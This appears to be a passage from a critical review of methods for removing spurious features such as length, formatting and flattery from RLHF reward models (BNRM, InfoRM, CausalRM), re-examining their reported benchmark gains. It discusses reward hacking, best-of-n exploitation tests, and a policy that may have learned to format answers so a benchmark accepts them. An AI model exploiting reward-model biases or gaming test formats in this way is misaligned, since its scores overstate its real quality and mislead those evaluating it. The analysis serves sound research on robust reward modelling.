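BNRM gained 2.7 points on the hard pairs and 6.5 on the easy ones, which widened the gap between them from 42.8 to 46.6 points. A model that stopped relying on style should improve on the hard pairs but lose some accuracy on the easy ones, where style had been helping. Nearly all of BNRM's overall gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 75.1% to 86.5%. The average gain on chat, maths and code was about 0.4 points.

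The correlation between length and score can fall without much change in which answers the model prefers, because it pools answers to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. If an ordinary model gives high scores to every answer to a maths question, and those answers are long, the pooled correlation will be high even if length never affects which answer in a pair scores higher. A method that evens out the levels will lower the correlation without changing the rankings within each prompt. Comparing the scores of a short and a long version of the same answer would be a better test.

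Duan and colleagues credit the global weights Φ with most of the debiasing. In 64.9% of test pairs, the activations alone ranked the pair correctly and the weights widened the margin. In another 25.5%, the activations alone ranked the pair wrongly and the weights suppressed the misleading factors. These shares add up to 90.4%, yet the Gemma 2B version averages only 72.5% on RewardBench. The counts may therefore include pairs that the model still gets wrong, or come from a larger version.

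The weights are also trained on the same preference labels as the rest of the model, so a length factor that helps predict those labels will keep a positive weight, as it would in an ordinary reward model. One of the 20 factors with the largest weights responds to numbered steps, bullet points and clear subheadings. According to the description that Duan and colleagues generated with GPT-5, this factor captures instructional style more than correctness. Factors for step-by-step or list-like writing appeared in all five training runs they compared, so BNRM seems to have kept some formatting features.

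### BNRM and InfoRM compared

Duan and colleagues also trained InfoRM on the same data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with BNRM first and InfoRM second. Gemma 2 is newer than Gemma, and both versions have about two billion parameters. The Unified-Feedback data set supplied the training pairs, and the other three benchmarks test generalisation.

| Model and training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
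|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 40,000 | 74.2 / 71.6 | 83.6 / 83.9 | 75.2 / 71.4 | 72.5 / 71.2 |
| Gemma, 400,000 | 77.0 / 76.2 | 86.4 / 85.4 | 76.1 / 74.6 | 73.2 / 72.7 |
| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 77.2 / 73.9 | 87.8 / 83.9 | 76.8 / 74.6 | 79.7 / 79.2 |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 78.8 / 77.3 | 88.2 / 85.4 | 78.2 / 76.3 | 79.5 / 80.7 |

BNRM was more accurate than InfoRM in 14 of the 16 comparisons. InfoRM led slightly in one comparison on HHH-Alignment, and by 1.2 points on RewardBench with Gemma 2 and 400,000 pairs. In that second setting, InfoRM scored 57.0% on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, compared with 51.7% for BNRM.

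BNRM also did better than the ordinary reward model when some of the preference labels were randomly reversed. These random errors have no connection with length or formatting, so part of BNRM's advantage is probably a general resistance to overfitting, which would help on new data whether or not the model had dropped any shortcuts.

### The policies that BNRM trained

A reward model is useful only if it improves the policy trained with it. Duan and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter policies and report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.83% to 74.98% for one and from 55.68% to 62.25% for the other. But the starting models' individual scores in the same table average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 points, not 12.2 and 6.6.

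The lower figures match the averages in Li and colleagues' paper, which include a ninth benchmark, ProcessBench. The two starting models' ProcessBench scores of only 25.4% and 4.5% lowered their averages. Duan and colleagues leave ProcessBench out of their table but keep the nine-benchmark averages for all the earlier methods.

The next table shows averages recalculated over the eight benchmarks that both papers report. The Skywork reward model is a popular open model with no special method for removing bias. PoE and ALBM are methods for reducing length bias.

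| Source of the reward | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| Skywork | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| PoE | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| ALBM | 68.6 | 63.6 |
| InfoRM | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| DIR | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| BNRM | 75.0 | 62.3 |

BNRM has the highest average for the first policy but ranks below Skywork, both length methods and DIR for the second. The second policy's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 72.5% to 60.7%. InfoRM left both averages almost unchanged.

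Two benchmarks account for most of BNRM's gain with the first policy. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, and accuracy on RACE, a reading test, rose from 66.5% to 83.3%. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 0.6 points. Training on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to teach a model that many new facts, so the policy may have learned to format its answers in a way the test accepts. That would be a real change in behaviour, but it would provide little evidence about spurious features in the reward.

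Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and the model it started from before RLHF, without knowing which model wrote them. On average, they preferred the BNRM policy's answer in 51% of pairs and the starting model's in 31%. The comparison didn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, so it can't show whether BNRM was a better source of reward.

A separate test measured reward hacking more directly. The researchers sampled up to 405 answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and scored that answer with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. With Gemma 2, BNRM's picks scored highest and the ordinary reward model's picks scored lowest. This supports the claim that BNRM is harder to exploit, as long as the larger model doesn't share BNRM's biases.

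### What a bottleneck discards

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show which features a bottleneck has removed. In *Compression at a Cost* (ICML 2026), Liu and Shukla trained reward models with different compression weights on preference data about safety. They then trained one sparse autoencoder on the representation just before the bottleneck and another on the representation just after it, and compared the features each one found.

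The spurious features disappeared completely. But the safety-relevant features also became weaker, and the aggregate RewardBench score was lower than an ordinary reward model's even at the best compression weight. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produced a reward model that specialises in judging safety but is worse at modelling general preferences.

A bottleneck penalises all information about the input. In a safety data set, a feature that identifies good code may rarely help to predict the preferred answer, so compression removes it and the reward model does worse on questions about code. Miao and colleagues found the opposite effect on RewardBench, but they trained InfoRM on pairs about helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Whether a bottleneck helps or harms general performance may therefore depend on the breadth of the preference data.

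The complete disappearance of the spurious features is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence for premise 2 if those features predicted the labels. If they did not, they were nuisances, and the theory predicts their removal. The features may also still be present, because a sparse autoencoder can fail to find a feature that the code has merged with others. Training a classifier to recover the spurious attribute from the compressed code would test this, as would changing the attribute in an answer and checking whether the score changes.

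### Separating the factors explicitly

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this loss by giving unwanted information a place of its own. Their method, CausalRM, splits the language model's representation h of a prompt and answer into two noisy codes, a "causal" code C and a "non-causal" code N. It combines four steps:

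1. A linear layer computes the score from C alone, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss trains it.
2. A bottleneck penalises the information that C keeps about h, and a similar penalty applies to N.
3. A decoder reconstructs h from C and N together, so the two codes can't both discard the same information.
4. An adversary, a second scoring layer, tries to predict people's preferences from N, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail.

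C is meant to hold quality, and N is meant to hold length, style and flattery. Unlike DIR, this method doesn't require the developer to list the unwanted features.

The fourth step creates a problem if an unwanted feature predicts the labels. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs. If N contains length, the adversary can use it to predict their choices, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from N. The decoder still needs length to reconstruct h, so length is likely to end up in C, which the score depends on. The objective therefore separates features by whether they predict the training labels, so it puts nuisance features in N as intended but may put spurious features in C.

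The bottleneck on C has the opposite effect, because encoding length there also uses information. Whether length stays out of C then depends on how much it improves prediction and on the relative weights of the penalties, as in InfoRM.

Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on mathematics and open-ended dialogue, using 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They report more accurate reward models, better policies, and less sensitivity to length and flattery than with earlier methods. These results suggest that the split can help in practice, but the names "causal" and "non-causal" describe what the researchers want the codes to contain. Scoring answers that differ only in length would show whether C contains information about length.
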